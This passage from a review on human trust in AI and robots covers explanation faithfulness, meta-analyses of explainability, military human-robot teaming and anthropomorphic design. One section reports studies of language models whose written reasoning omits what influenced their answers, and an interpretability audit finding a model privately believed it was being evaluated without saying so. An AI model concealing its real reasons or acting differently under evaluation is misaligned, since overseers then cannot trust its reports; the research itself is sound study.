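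The argument needs all three premises. If an explanation is unfaithful, people will be judging reasons that didn't produce the output. If they can't assess the reasons, a faithful explanation won't help them. And if wrong outputs come with reasons as good as those for right outputs, even an expert with a faithful explanation can't tell which outputs are wrong.

### Whether explanations reveal the real reasons

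Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unveiling the hidden layer* that feature attributions can be incomplete, imprecise or even misleading because they only approximate what a complex model does.

Verbal rationales can be further removed from the calculation that produced the output. Marusich and colleagues told GPT-4o, a language model, to state "pass" or "fail" first and then explain, so it could not have used the explanation to reach its answer. They also asked for neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive versions. The prediction was the same in all three versions for 55 of 58 students, although text analysis confirmed that the explanations differed in persuasiveness. How convincing an explanation sounded therefore depended largely on what the researchers had asked for, and readers could not safely use it to judge how likely the prediction was to be right.

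Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave earlier language models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written explanations gave other reasons and did not mention the pattern.

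Researchers can also try to explain a model from its internal activity instead of its written output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one such method, developed at the AI company Anthropic, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a language model turns a set of the model's internal values into a text description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the values from the text. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers supported their audit findings with independent methods.

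Their training process does not directly reward faithful descriptions, though. A description could contain enough information to reconstruct the internal values and still include a false detail that does not affect the reconstruction but misleads a human reader. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training, so this risk is a reason to check them rather than dismiss them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved its focus from fully understanding neural networks towards more immediate safety work. The team does not yet consider tools that translate internal activity into text reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Frontier models' visible reasoning is also becoming less complete, because they do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

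Explanations of simple interpretable models give the real reasons for an output, and a good attribution method gives them approximately. Showing that a verbal rationale gives the real reasons requires separate evidence.

### Whether people can judge the reasons

People often turn to a machine because a task is hard for them, and that difficulty can also keep them from judging the machine's reasons. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants answered difficult questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. After the explanation it was 48.8%, although their confidence had risen over the three stages.

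The researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Participants could have expected to do much better than 50% by adopting its answers, so many of them were rejecting good advice, and the explanations did not correct this undertrust.

People may also base their trust on who built a system rather than on the reasons it gives. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped to create a digital tool that estimated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of its data and calculations, but this had little effect on their experience of the tool or their intention to use it. They trusted it largely because they believed that researchers, not a company seeking profit, had built it. In Lee and See's terms, they were judging the tool's purpose more than its process.

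The form of an explanation can help or hinder the person using it. Haag reports that in Herm's study of medical images, explanations of why a model reached its output required less mental effort than more complicated types, and people performed better with them. In an investment task studied by Bauer and colleagues, explanations of the same general type changed how people weighed the available information and sometimes led to worse decisions. Haag suggests that an explanation works best when its form suits the mental work a task requires. This is plausible, but designers can make only limited use of it until someone can predict which form will suit a new task.

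### Whether good reasons mean a right answer

The student in the table might still fail the course, perhaps because of illness or dislike of the subject, neither of which showed in the data. The prediction would then be wrong, even if the attribution was faithful and a teacher was right to think that regular study and a clean record were good grounds for predicting a pass. In tasks like this, there can be good reasons for a wrong prediction without any fault in the model's reasoning.

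Whether an explanation helps depends on how much more often a model gives plausible reasons for right outputs than for wrong ones. Suppose a model predicts whether students will pass or fail, and is right 70% of the time. A reader who knows nothing else about a student follows the model when its reasons seem plausible and chooses the opposite answer when they don't.

| Share of outputs with plausible reasons | Chance the model is right if its reasons are plausible | Chance it is right if they are not | Reader's accuracy |
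|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of right outputs, 80% of wrong ones | 72% | 54% | 69% |
| 90% of right outputs, 20% of wrong ones | 91% | 23% | 87% |

In the first case, the model is more likely to be right than wrong even when its reasons look poor, so the reader would do better to ignore the explanations and always follow the model, which gives an accuracy of 70%. In the second case, the explanations raise the reader's accuracy by 17 percentage points. Fluent language models may often be closer to the first case, since they can write a plausible rationale for almost any answer.

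The results from Marusich and colleagues also look more like the first case. Their 320 participants each made 20 predictions, either about students or about whether people earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction and a table of facts about each person, and three-quarters of participants also saw one of the three kinds of verbal rationale. After each answer, participants learned whether they were right.

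The rationales did not significantly change accuracy. Participants followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral rationale than when they saw the prediction alone. In an exploratory analysis, their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on correct ones. Participants had shown some ability to distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones when they saw the prediction alone, and the rationales appeared to weaken that ability.

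Participants did not rely on the AI most when its rationales were written to be extremely persuasive. These rationales slowed them down, and Marusich and colleagues suggest that participants may have found them unconvincing. About 30% of participants outperformed the AI when they saw only its prediction, compared with about 23% with either type of persuasive rationale, but this difference could be due to chance. The rationales came from GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but the researchers compared them with rationales from newer models and did not expect substantially different results.

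The rationales in this task mostly restated facts that participants could already see. An estimate of the model's uncertainty can add new information, and Marusich and colleagues found in earlier work that such estimates improved people's decisions.

### What the meta-analyses found about explanations

Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). This means the two shared about 4% of their variation. Most of the studies predate the widespread use of generative AI, and Atf and Lewis say their focus is on other kinds of system.

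Heterogeneity was high, with about 78% of the variation between results reflecting real differences between studies rather than chance. The reported variance of 0.009 implies that the true correlation in most settings would lie between about 0.01 and 0.38. A designer who adds explanations to a machine could therefore see almost no change in trust or a moderate one.

Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in the abstract but weak in the results, where they define a weak correlation as one between 0.1 and 0.3. "Weak" is correct by that definition. They also give two figures for the same analysis, 0.196 and 0.194.

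Atf and Lewis say they excluded qualitative and mixed studies that reported no statistical indicators, yet they also say that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust by qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. Those 30 may have reported some statistics, but Atf and Lewis don't explain how they obtained a correlation from each. The pooled figure is best treated as a rough indication that trust and explainability are correlated, and it does not show whether the trust was accurate.

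Haag pooled 33 studies of performance from 27 articles. All were experiments that assigned different people to different kinds of support, and all used classification tasks, such as predicting a pass or a fail. People who received an AI's output with an explanation performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who saw the AI's output alone (0.01 to 0.16). If scores are bell-shaped, the smaller difference means that about 54% of people with explanations would score above the average of those who saw only the output.

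Even this small gain may be an overestimate. The difference was 0.28 in the few studies with a high risk of bias, but 0.05 and not statistically significant (−0.04 to 0.14) in those with a low risk. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions (estimated effect 0.11), example-based explanations (0.07) and counterfactuals (−0.02).

An earlier meta-analysis with much less data, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues' *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), found that explanations added 0.07 to the performance of people who already had the AI's output, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Four years of further experiments have narrowed the uncertainty but hardly changed the estimate.

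These averages don't rule out larger benefits in particular settings. Haag measured whether decisions were correct, not how long they took, and excluded studies in which people saw explanations after a task to help them with the next one. Explanations might help the office group learn over several weeks which invoices its agent tends to get wrong, but his analysis would not include that benefit. Most of the studies also used post-hoc explanations, so they provide little evidence about interpretable models.

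The two sets of results suggest that explanations may affect trust more than performance. If a correlation of 0.196 came from comparing two equal-sized groups, it would correspond to a standardized difference of about 0.4, more than four times Haag's estimate for performance. The comparison is rough, because the studies differ and a correlation does not show that explanations caused the trust. Still, if an explanation raises trust without improving decisions, some of the added trust is probably misplaced.

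### Why explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

An explanation usually presents only the case for the machine's answer. If the machine wrongly predicts that a student will pass, someone who correctly expected the student to fail would read several reasons for a pass and none for their own view. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on book reviews, beer reviews and questions from a law-school admission test. Schemmer and colleagues cite this work as evidence that explanations can persuade people to follow incorrect suggestions.

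People may also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, or feel that a machine that can explain its output shares responsibility for the result. Matschak and colleagues tested both possibilities with 200 participants. Each participant judged whether 12 cars were priced above or below $15,000, and could revise each judgement after seeing an AI's prediction. About half also saw a SHAP explanation. The researchers altered some of the AI's input data so that it was right only 50% of the time, and they gave participants no feedback.

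On average, participants changed 1.0 right answers to wrong ones and 0.6 wrong answers to right ones. Consulting the AI therefore lowered their scores by about 0.4 correct answers out of 12.

The researchers' statistical model contains opposing effects. The coefficients below are standardized, and a positive coefficient means more changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

| Link between finding the AI transparent and adopting its mistakes | Coefficient |
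|---|---|
| Direct link | −0.26 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.21 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | +0.22 |
| Total | +0.17 |

By this account, people who understood the AI's reasoning were better at resisting its mistakes, but they also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, which outweighed this benefit. None of these factors significantly predicted changes from a wrong answer to a right one.

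The evidence that explanations caused people to accept wrong advice is weak. Seeing an explanation raised perceived transparency by only 0.19, so the implied effect on harmful changes is about 0.19 × 0.17, or 0.03. The simple correlation between having explanations and adopting mistakes was 0.105, which could easily arise by chance among 200 people.

Matschak and colleagues also randomised who saw explanations, but not who found the AI transparent, competent or responsible. They asked participants about these impressions after the task, so some may have followed the AI for other reasons and then rated it highly to make sense of what they had done. The experiment therefore offers only a plausible mechanism. The AI was also an unusually poor adviser, right half the time on a two-way choice, so the balance of effects could differ with a better one.

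Marusich and colleagues cite Steyvers and colleagues, who found that people tend to overestimate a language model's accuracy when it provides an explanation. They also cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did.

### When an explanation makes an answer cheap to check

Defenders of explanations can reply that many of these experiments used tasks in which nobody could verify the answer. For example, no record shows whether a student will pass a course until it is over. An explanation may be much more useful if it directs people to something they can check.

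Suppose the office group's agent matches 95% of invoices correctly, and each wrong match takes an hour to sort out later. Leaving an invoice unchecked then adds three minutes of later work on average, so a full check that takes ten minutes isn't worthwhile. If the agent identifies the exact purchase order line it matched, a colleague can compare that line with the invoice in one minute, and checking saves time (assuming the check catches the error). In general, a check is worthwhile when it takes less time than the chance of an error multiplied by the time needed to fix the error later. Identifying the line lowers the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile from about 17% to about 2%.

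"The supplier and amount are consistent with an existing order" would also be an explanation, but it would save the colleague almost no work. It might even discourage them from checking the match by making it sound already confirmed.

Some experimental evidence supports this reply. In the quiz tournaments described earlier, Gor and colleagues found that explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. Players could compare the cited clue with the question. The AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched. According to Gor and colleagues, work by Vasconcelos and colleagues shows that explanations help more when they reveal where and why an AI might fail than when they describe its reasoning in general terms.

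An explanation that people use to check an output doesn't have to be faithful to how the machine produced it. If the agent points to an order line and the supplier, goods and amount all agree, the match is sound however the agent found it. Faithfulness matters more when people want to predict what a machine will do next or find out whether it uses factors it shouldn't. A school could verify every fact in a rationale about a student's attendance and still not discover that the model had relied on the father's job.

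People also have to use the evidence they are given. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a fact-checking study in which participants could use an AI's verdict, its explanation and the underlying evidence. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanation more often (a correlation of 0.26), while those who used the evidence more tended to trust the AI less. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If this pattern is general, the people most likely to overtrust a machine are also the least likely to check the evidence that could reveal its mistakes.

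Matschak and colleagues suggest that designers could have people record their own answer before they see the AI's explanation, or require them to justify a change of mind. Either step would make every decision take more work, including the many that the machine gets right. A quick check covers only the information the explanation points to. A colleague who confirms that an invoice matches its order will not notice that the group paid a duplicate last month, unless the agent also shows the payment history.

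## Whether trust needs all three

A patrol leader who knows a robot's record, sees its current state and understands why it acts as it does is better placed than one who knows only the record. But people have good reason to depend on medicines, dogs and colleagues that lack at least one of the three, so the popular claim that people need all three before they can trust a machine is false if taken literally. The claim is more convincing when a team takes a machine into conditions that nobody has tested.

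### The argument for all three

The best case for the claim runs as follows:

1. A person who depends on a teammate when a mistake could cause harm needs grounds for expecting the teammate to succeed.
2. A track record supplies those grounds for familiar conditions.
3. In new conditions, the record is no longer enough. The person also needs to know the teammate's state, to see whether the change has affected it, and its reasons, to judge whether they still hold.
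4. Teams regularly meet new conditions.
5. Therefore, a team needs its machine to be reliable, transparent and explainable.

Suppose the patrol's robot was right on 18 of 20 missions in open ground, all in summer, and the next mission is in snow. The earlier estimate of 0.86 applies only if snow makes no difference. A display showing that the camera has lost half its usual contrast would warn the leader that snow might matter. Snow may do no harm if the robot's explanations show that it finds people by body heat, but if they show that it looks for trampled grass, which snow would cover, the leader should leave the robot behind.

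The third step is the weak one, because insight into the machine is only one way to judge whether to trust it in new conditions. The leader could also hide some soldiers in the snow near the base and count how many the robot finds, or ask a unit that has used the same model in winter. Insight matters most when the team has no time for trials or can't tolerate a single mistake.

### Three readings of the claim

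People who say that trust "depends on" these properties may mean any of three things.

| Reading | Meaning | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Each property makes people trust the machine more | Experiments where adding the property leaves trust unchanged |
| Justifying | Each property gives people good reason to trust the machine | Cases where the property doesn't help people tell when the machine will be right |
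| Necessary | Trust is impossible, or unjustified, unless the machine has all three | A single case of justified trust without one of them |

There is good evidence that a machine's reliability affects how much people trust it. The evidence is mixed for transparency and weak for explainability. Some displays and explanations give people good reason to trust a machine, but a fluent rationale does not if the machine would produce one just as easily for a wrong answer.

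The claim that trust needs all three could mean that people never trust a machine without them, or that such trust is never justified. The first claim is wrong, because participants in the safari experiment soon trusted a cat-feeding robot on its record alone, so only the second is worth testing.

### Four hard cases

According to *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, several authors have suggested that putting interpretability first in medicine may be a "lethal prejudice". They argue that where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing is a better guide than an explanation, and choosing a less accurate tool leads to avoidable deaths. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and its results justified them. Convincing theories, meanwhile, have led to harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing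 more tissue would stop breast cancer returning, until clinical trials showed otherwise. If 1,000 patients have a disease, and a neural network that nobody can follow detects 95% of cases while the best interpretable model detects 90%, choosing the interpretable model means missing 50 more cases.

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends interpretability partly on the ground that clinicians may prefer it to greater accuracy. If doctors acted on 85% of the opaque system's correct findings and 95% of the interpretable system's, the interpretable one would lead to treatment in more cases (86% against 81%). Doctors' willingness to use a system could therefore affect treatment substantially, but this doesn't show that their preference is justified.

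A neural network that Caruana and colleagues studied presents a more serious difficulty. It predicted the risk of death from pneumonia, and it ranked patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. The prediction was accurate for patients who received the usual care, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would have endangered people with asthma. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

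Defenders of opaque systems reply that the fault would lie in how the system was used, and that hospitals should use a system only for decisions it has been tested on. Such a test would have exposed the problem, but someone has to think of running it, and a readable model can reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for. That is an advantage of interpretability, even if interpretability isn't necessary for trust.

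A search dog is a clearer counterexample to the need for explanations. It can't say why it has stopped at a particular wall, but its handler has good reason to dig there if the dog is well trained and usually right. The dog is a weaker counterexample to the need for transparency, because the handler can see when it is tired, distracted or excited by a scent.

Human experts sometimes can't explain their judgements either. If an experienced radiologist says that a scan looks wrong but can't say why, her record gives colleagues good reason to order another test, though probably not to operate. Wood argues that people are fundamentally opaque and that we trust them anyway, so trust has never required transparency. This is right about mechanisms, since we trust colleagues without knowing how their brains produce judgements. But colleagues can ask the radiologist how sure she is and whether she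 has seen a similar case before, and her answers give them much the same information as a transparent display would.

The fourth case is a machine that is transparent and explainable but often fails. For example, a scouting robot might mark everything warm and moving as a threat. Its display is complete, and its explanations are faithful and simple, but in sheep country nine out of ten of its reports are wrong. The patrol shouldn't trust those reports. It might reasonably trust the robot where there is no livestock, and the patrol can work this out because it understands the robot's rule.

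The three properties are therefore not equally important. A team cannot do without reliability in the cases where it depends on the machine. Transparency and explainability help the team find out where the machine is reliable, but other evidence can sometimes show this instead.

### Handlers of opaque systems

Wood uses the working dog as a model for teams that include opaque AI, especially in war. He prefers to call the person in charge a "handler" because "user" suggests a predictable tool such as a hammer. Handlers trust their dogs because they are familiar with them, not because they know how a dog's brain works. Wood points out that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist might, who knows far more about why animals behave as they do.

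Under the proposal, handlers work with a system throughout its life. They join during its training, study its training data and try to trick or break it. In the field, they judge whether it is safe and lawful to use, much as a dog handler decides when to let go of the leash, and they are responsible for what follows. Afterwards, they help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining. Wood expects this experience to give handlers sound gut feelings about when a system will fail, which they can use when there is no time to study an explanation. He accepts that explanations could help a handler who already knows the system, but warns that they could also create a false sense of security.

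He also admits that the comparison with dogs has limits:

- A fault in a networked AI system can spread to many weapons at once.
- Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, while an AI system may fail because of bad training data or electronic attack, so its handler has to watch for different signs.
- A dog's mistake usually belongs to one situation, but an AI system's mistake may point to a wider defect.
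- A dog can be sincere, and it is unclear how an AI system could be.
- Attachment to a machine can defeat its purpose. One bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

To limit the last problem, Wood suggests pairing each handler with a particular AI program and treating the vehicles it runs on as expendable.

Relying on familiarity has other problems. Handlers can learn only from failures that occur. If a system makes a serious error once in 1,000 uses, a handler who has used it 200 times has an 82% chance of never having seen one. An update can change where the system fails and make old gut feelings misleading. Long experience may also make people less watchful. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes a flight-simulator experiment in which 25 pilots missed 55% of automation failures, and the more experienced pilots were less likely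 to notice them.

Many teams also have no access to their machine's training. The office group's invoice agent probably runs on a model that an outside company trained for millions of customers. The group can still borrow part of Wood's method by testing the agent on awkward invoices before giving it access to the accounts. Wood presents his proposal as a sketch and reports no experiment comparing handlers with ordinary users. Until someone runs one, it is uncertain whether handlers could foresee enough of a system's failures to be fairly held responsible for them.

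### Experiments that vary two properties together

A team would need fewer than three of these properties if one could make up for another. To test this, Kluy and Roesler's *Working with Industrial Cobots* (2021) showed 124 people online videos of cobots, industrial robots that work alongside people. The robots varied in reliability (how often they made errors) and transparency (the information that accompanied them). Participants found the more reliable robots more intelligent, likeable and trustworthy, and the more transparent ones safer and more intelligent. Reliability affected trust less when the robot was transparent.

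Kluy and Roesler conclude that carefully selected information can counteract the negative effects of failures. The result could also mean that trust is less well calibrated. If transparency leads people to trust reliable and unreliable robots more similarly, their trust has poorer resolution. That would be harmless only if the information also helped them work around the unreliable robot's errors.

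In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) analysed data from 140 online participants who searched buildings in a simulated town with a scouting robot. The robot declared each building safe or dangerous, and the participant then decided whether to spend time putting on protective gear. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died and had to start again.

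One version of the robot was always right, while the other had a faulty camera and sometimes missed gunmen. Each version gave its verdict alone, with a confidence level, or with a list of what its sensors had detected. The confidence level is a form of transparency, and the list is closer to an explanation.

| Robot | Information | Trust (1–7) | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
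| Faulty | Verdict only | 4.31 | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Faulty | Confidence level | 6.15 | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Faulty | Sensor readings | 6.07 | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Always right | Verdict only | 6.39 | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| Always right | Confidence level | 6.18 | 87.8% | 94.7% |
| Always right | Sensor readings | 6.57 | 93.0% | 91.7% |

Both kinds of information improved trust, decisions and mission success with the faulty robot, but neither made a significant difference with the robot that was always right, perhaps because trust in it was already near the top of the scale.

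Participants who received the extra information trusted the faulty robot almost as much as others trusted the perfect one, but their decisions suggest that this was not overtrust. The faulty robot was wrong about 16.7% of the time. If that share was the same in every group, the published averages imply that participants who saw only its verdict followed about 78% of its correct advice and 57% of its wrong advice. Those who also saw confidence levels followed about 96% of the correct advice and 28% of the wrong advice, and those who also saw sensor readings followed about 91% and 34%. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that the extra information helped participants tell good advice from bad.

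They could do this because the robot's other sensors still worked. The robot's confidence dropped when those sensors contradicted the camera, and participants with the sensor readings could notice that the microphone had picked up a hostile conversation in a building where the camera showed nobody. Participants who saw only the confidence level also reported that they understood the robot's decision-making. The percentage was enough for deciding when to put on protective gear, but they could not have learned from it that the camera was broken, which they would have needed to know to repair the robot.

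Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) found more mixed results in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. Their participants chose between uncrewed vehicles with help from an automated adviser that was right 65% or 90% of the time. A more transparent display made decisions faster and more accurate overall. It eliminated the extra disuse of the less reliable adviser but did not reduce misuse of the more reliable one. People may stop checking a highly reliable machine even when its display makes checking easy.

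Transparency doesn't always protect trust from errors. Konaev and colleagues describe an experiment with the Autonomous Squad Member in which the robot's mistakes lowered trust, and a transparent display did not reduce the loss. In the virtual military mission run by Kox and colleagues, trust in the robot fell by about the same amount after a failed crossing whether or not the robot had explained its detour.

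These experiments suggest that one property can partly compensate for another. Information can make up for poor reliability if it identifies the doubtful outputs and people have a good alternative, such as putting on protective gear. High reliability can make up for missing information as long as conditions stay the same. None of the experiments varied reliability, transparency and explainability separately, so they can't show whether a team with two of the properties gains much from the third.

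### The limits of building trust into the system

People may still not trust a machine accurately even if it has all three properties. Konaev and colleagues make this argument in *Trusted Partners*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They criticise the idea that engineers can "build trust into the system" by including trust-related features in its requirements and design and certifying them through tests. One such feature might let soldiers in a convoy of partly driverless trucks ask what a truck would do if it met an obstacle. Konaev and colleagues consider these features necessary but not sufficient, because trust also depends on the person, the situation and the organisation.

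In a survey of 18,000 adults, 70% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States. In an Army Research Laboratory study, four groups of people with different backgrounds, personalities and initial attitudes also reacted differently to automated driving. A display that helps one soldier judge how much to trust a truck may therefore fail to help the soldier who takes over the next day.

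Their main example of overtrust is a friendly-fire incident in Iraq on 2 April 2003. A US Patriot missile-defence system misclassified a Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge told crews to ready their launchers, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired seconds later and killed the pilot. Investigators partly blamed operators' "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation", which the air-defence culture of the time encouraged. Training also gave operators too little practice in telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. But the misclassification and the automatic firing were technical causes, and better engineering might also have prevented the death. The incident therefore doesn't separate human causes from technical ones as clearly as it would need to in order to support their argument.

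The evidence that defence research neglected this side comes from a word count. Konaev and colleagues searched US military budget documents for 2020 and found that only 18 of 789 research components on autonomy, and 11 of 287 on AI, mentioned "trust". They acknowledge that other descriptions used related terms such as "reliability" and "explainability". The count therefore shows that trust was rarely an explicit subject, but it doesn't show that the programmes ignored everything relevant to trust. It is also several years old, though the case for studying people as well as machines doesn't depend on it.

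Konaev and colleagues suggest that reliability may matter more than transparency and explainability. They call for more research on how reliability and explainability interact.

### Testing, certification and training

Testing can extend a machine's record to conditions that a team hasn't met. If the patrol's robot completes 300 trials in snow without a failure, the army can be 95% confident that its failure rate in such trials is below about 1%. That result is little evidence of how the robot would perform in a blizzard if all the trials took place on clear days.

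Certification passes this evidence on to people who never saw the tests. A leader can reasonably depend on an unfamiliar robot if a competent, independent body has certified it for the conditions at hand. The certificate should name those conditions, just as regulators approve a drug for particular uses. It also has to lapse or be renewed when the machine changes. Konaev and colleagues warn against assuming that a system that keeps learning will stay trustworthy. They present certification as part of an engineering approach and give no experimental evidence that certificates make people's reliance more accurate.

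The evidence for training is more direct. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people used an imperfect automated aid to avoid collisions in a simplified simulation of ships at sea. They were more likely to follow the aid's advice, and performed better, when instructions told them beforehand which features of the situation it considered.

Training together may also help soldiers learn how a machine behaves before their lives depend on it. Squad X, a DARPA programme, teamed infantry squads with ground and air robots. CSET reports that one lesson from its early 2019 experiments was that units should include the AI in planning and rehearsing a mission, so that soldiers can "wrestle with how to trust AI". This lesson came from field experience rather than from a comparison with squads that had skipped the rehearsal.

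Training can also make trust less accurate. Konaev and colleagues cite evidence that it sometimes reduces complacency, as people learn how reliable a system is, but sometimes increases over-reliance, as they get used to the system. Rehearsals should therefore include failures as well as successes, particularly failures that a team is unlikely to meet in ordinary use.

### Provisional trust in temporary teams

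Some teams have no time to train together. In 1996, Debra Meyerson and colleagues introduced the idea of swift trust to explain how people who have never met can start working together at once. Members of a temporary team judge one another quickly by categories such as role, and act as if they already trusted one another. They then check whether that trust was justified and adjust. Shared norms about competent behaviour help to keep them from becoming overconfident in one another. Some researchers consider this a way of managing risk rather than real trust.

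Much of the research on swift trust concerns human teams, such as groups that work together online from different countries. If the idea also applies to machines, it would explain why a label can matter so much. The volunteers in the smoke-filled corridor, for example, may have relied on the robot's role as an emergency guide. Anyone can give a robot that label without the qualifications a human would usually need for the role.

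Swift trust is also hard to correct, because people tend to notice evidence that confirms their first impression and miss evidence against it. A patrol that borrows a robot from another unit could guard against this by deciding in advance when to stop using it, for instance if the human scout checks its first ten reports and finds more than two wrong. Ten reports are too few to measure reliability precisely, but a robot that is right 90% of the time would have about a 93% chance of passing this test, while one that is right 60% of the time would have only about a 17% chance.

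## Human-like robots and acceptance by teammates

A robot can be reliable, transparent and explainable without resembling a person, but designers often add a face, a voice or a name in the hope that people will find it easier to work with. Experiments suggest that these features tend to make people trust and accept a robot more, although the effect is perhaps smaller when the robot is a collaborator than when it is a servant. There is little evidence that they improve a team's performance.

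### Human-like design and perceived human-likeness

Anthropomorphic features are human-like features of a machine that a designer can add or remove. Perceived human-likeness is how human the machine seems to a particular person, which a designer can influence but not determine. If a designer gives a patrol's scouting robot a voice and the name Max, one soldier may start to treat it as a comrade while another still sees it as a navigation device.

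The model of a robot can be only weakly related to how human-like or likeable people find it. Mara and colleagues, in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, pooled 131 evaluations of robots on the Godspeed questionnaire, which asks people to rate both qualities. The robot model explained only about 20% of the variation in human-likeness scores and about 4% of the variation in likeability. The rest could be due to what the robot was doing, who was rating it, or chance, since half the samples had 21 people or fewer.

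Machines that look nothing like people can also seem human, as bomb-disposal robots did to the soldiers described below. So if an experimenter adds a face to a robot and trust stays the same, either the face failed to make the robot seem human, or the robot seemed human but this didn't affect trust. The experimenter can tell which only by also measuring how human the robot seems to people.

### How human-like features might work

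In *On Seeing Human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that people are more likely to see human traits in a thing when their knowledge of people comes readily to mind, when they want to explain and predict what the thing does, or when they want company. Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me* reports Epley's explanation of the first influence, which is that people understand the world through what they know about humans, and eyes or a voice can trigger that knowledge automatically. On this theory, a soldier who is lonely or puzzled by a robot's erratic behaviour should be more likely to treat the robot as human, even if its design stays the same.

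Once a machine has triggered this knowledge, people may apply familiar social scripts to it. Researchers in the 1990s summed this up as "computers are social actors". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) describes experiments in which people were polite to computers, applied gender stereotypes to them and preferred working with computers they saw as teammates. Scripts can make a machine easier to use because people already know how to follow them, for example by taking turns in a conversation. They can also create false expectations. People may expect a robot scout to report dangers it wasn't asked to look for, as a human scout would.

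A machine that seems human may also seem to have a mind. Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, argue that seeming to have a mind makes a machine seem more competent, much as patients prefer a thoughtful doctor to a thoughtless one. They expect the effect to hold whatever the machine is for, so a military robot that seemed able to plan would also seem more lethal. People could therefore trust such a machine's ability without thinking that it means well.

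Another explanation draws on the psychologist Susan Fiske's work, which holds that people judge one another on competence (skill) and warmth (good intentions). These are close to Mayer and colleagues' ability and benevolence. Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues (2021), in *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, tested both qualities with online videos of Pepper, a humanoid service robot. In one experiment, 155 people watched Pepper guess which of three shells hid an object. It guessed correctly either three times out of four or one time out of four. In the human-like version, the robot had a name, spoke its answers and pointed at the shell. In the other version, it displayed its answers on a tablet. A second experiment, with 157 people, varied whether the robot's intentions were compatible with those of the human player.

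The robot's competence and warmth each increased trust, and neither effect differed significantly between its human-like and plain versions. The link between these qualities and the robot's perceived trustworthiness did vary somewhat with how human it seemed to each participant. But Christoforakos and colleagues could only control which version participants saw, so people who already found the robot trustworthy may have been readier to see it as human.

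The remaining mechanism is practical: human-like movement can help people predict what a robot will do. If a robot turns its head towards a shelf before reaching for it, a colleague can see where its arm is about to go and keep clear. People easily read intentions into movement, and in a classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel they did so even with animated triangles and a circle. The head turn makes the robot more transparent, and an arrow of light on the floor might work just as well.

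These mechanisms affect trust calibration differently. A colleague can tell from a robot's glance towards the shelf what it will do next, as long as its gaze and arm are properly linked, but cannot tell from a warm voice whether it has picked the right box.

### The acceptance argument

The claim that human-like features help a team can be set out as an argument:

1. Human-like features make a machine seem more human.
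2. People trust and accept a machine more when it seems more human.
3. A team works better when its members accept the machine.
4. Therefore, human-like features make a team work better.

Even if human-like features make a robot seem more human, seeming human increases acceptance, and acceptance improves teamwork, the overall effect could be tiny. If the correlations for these three steps were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the features affected teamwork only through this chain, their correlation with teamwork would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.032. They would then explain about 0.1% of the variation in how well teams work.

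*A Meta-Analysis on the Effectiveness of Anthropomorphism in Human-Robot Interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) is the broadest test of the argument, pooling 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. Its results support the middle of the argument much better than its conclusion.

A driving experiment by Waytz and colleagues, described below, gives some support for the first step. In it, a self-driving car seemed to people to have more of a mind when it had a name, a gender and a voice. But people can perceive the same design differently, so a designer can't rely on a particular feature to make a machine seem human.

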